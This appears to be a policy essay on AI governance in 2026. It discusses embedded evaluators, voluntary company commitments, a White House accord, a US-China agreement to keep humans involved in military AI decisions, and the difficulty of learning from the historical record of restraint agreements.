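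Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the consulting firm Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

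Still, the evaluators could eventually help rivals judge their relative strength. METR now works with both companies. In principle, a shared evaluator could confirm that two rivals were keeping to the same limit, or even tell them whether the gap between them was small, without revealing either one's secrets to the other. Neither company has asked METR to do this, and each would have to trust it with information its rival would want.

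Anthropic also claims to have shown restraint without any agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that the company has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, and such restraint would depend on the company's values rather than on its rivals' actions. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes principles for legislation, but rival states don't have that remedy.

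### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's preferred term for AI). In the one-page accord, the companies agree to monitor their models, maintain internal teams to check the controls, and accept outside audits, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

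According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the accord doesn't restrict how a company or the government uses a lead. Five days after the signing, Trump created a federal task force whose stated aim is to keep America the world leader in the technology.

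Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China announced an AI dialogue in late September, and that the White House said they would meet by November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on its purpose. The two governments are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and they expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI system from one country caused damage in the other that looked like a deliberate attack, but the dialogue doesn't oblige either side to slow down or hold back.

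Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Of the year's commitments, only this one directly restricts what a leading country may do with its technology. But it doesn't limit the purpose of an operation, so a president could personally order an AI-assisted attack that crippled the other country's defenses and still keep the agreement.

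Compliance would also be very hard to check. A government can see that its rival has launched an attack, but not whether a person approved it or how carefully that person considered the machine's advice. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so even its exact wording is uncertain. Both sides may keep it anyway because a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war, which would make this another case of restraint that owes little to an agreement.

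In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips that week. So the United States accepted a narrow limit on how it uses AI while trying to widen its lead, which is what would make a broader limit valuable to China.

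### Agreements that leave no record

Historical cases are a poor sample of attempts at restraint, because agreements that last are much easier to find than those that collapse in their first months. Suppose that half of all such agreements fail early, and that historians know of 90 percent of those that lasted but only 30 percent of those that failed. Three quarters of the agreements they can study would then have lasted, compared with half of all agreements. Proposals that never became agreements are even easier to miss. The Baruch Plan was one of these, and it is famous partly because the United States presented it in public.

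Secrecy can bias the sample in the other direction. To help end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States privately assured the Soviet Union that it would remove its missiles from Turkey. It did so within months, but American officials denied for years that there had been a deal. Successful restraint also tends to go unnoticed, whereas a breakdown may start a war that historians study. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so counting the known cases can't show how often such agreements work.

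Evidence about AI agreements already depends on what governments disclose. Outsiders know about the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions only because Bessent mentioned it on television. Any other promises the two governments have made in secret, including any they have already broken, are missing from the evidence.
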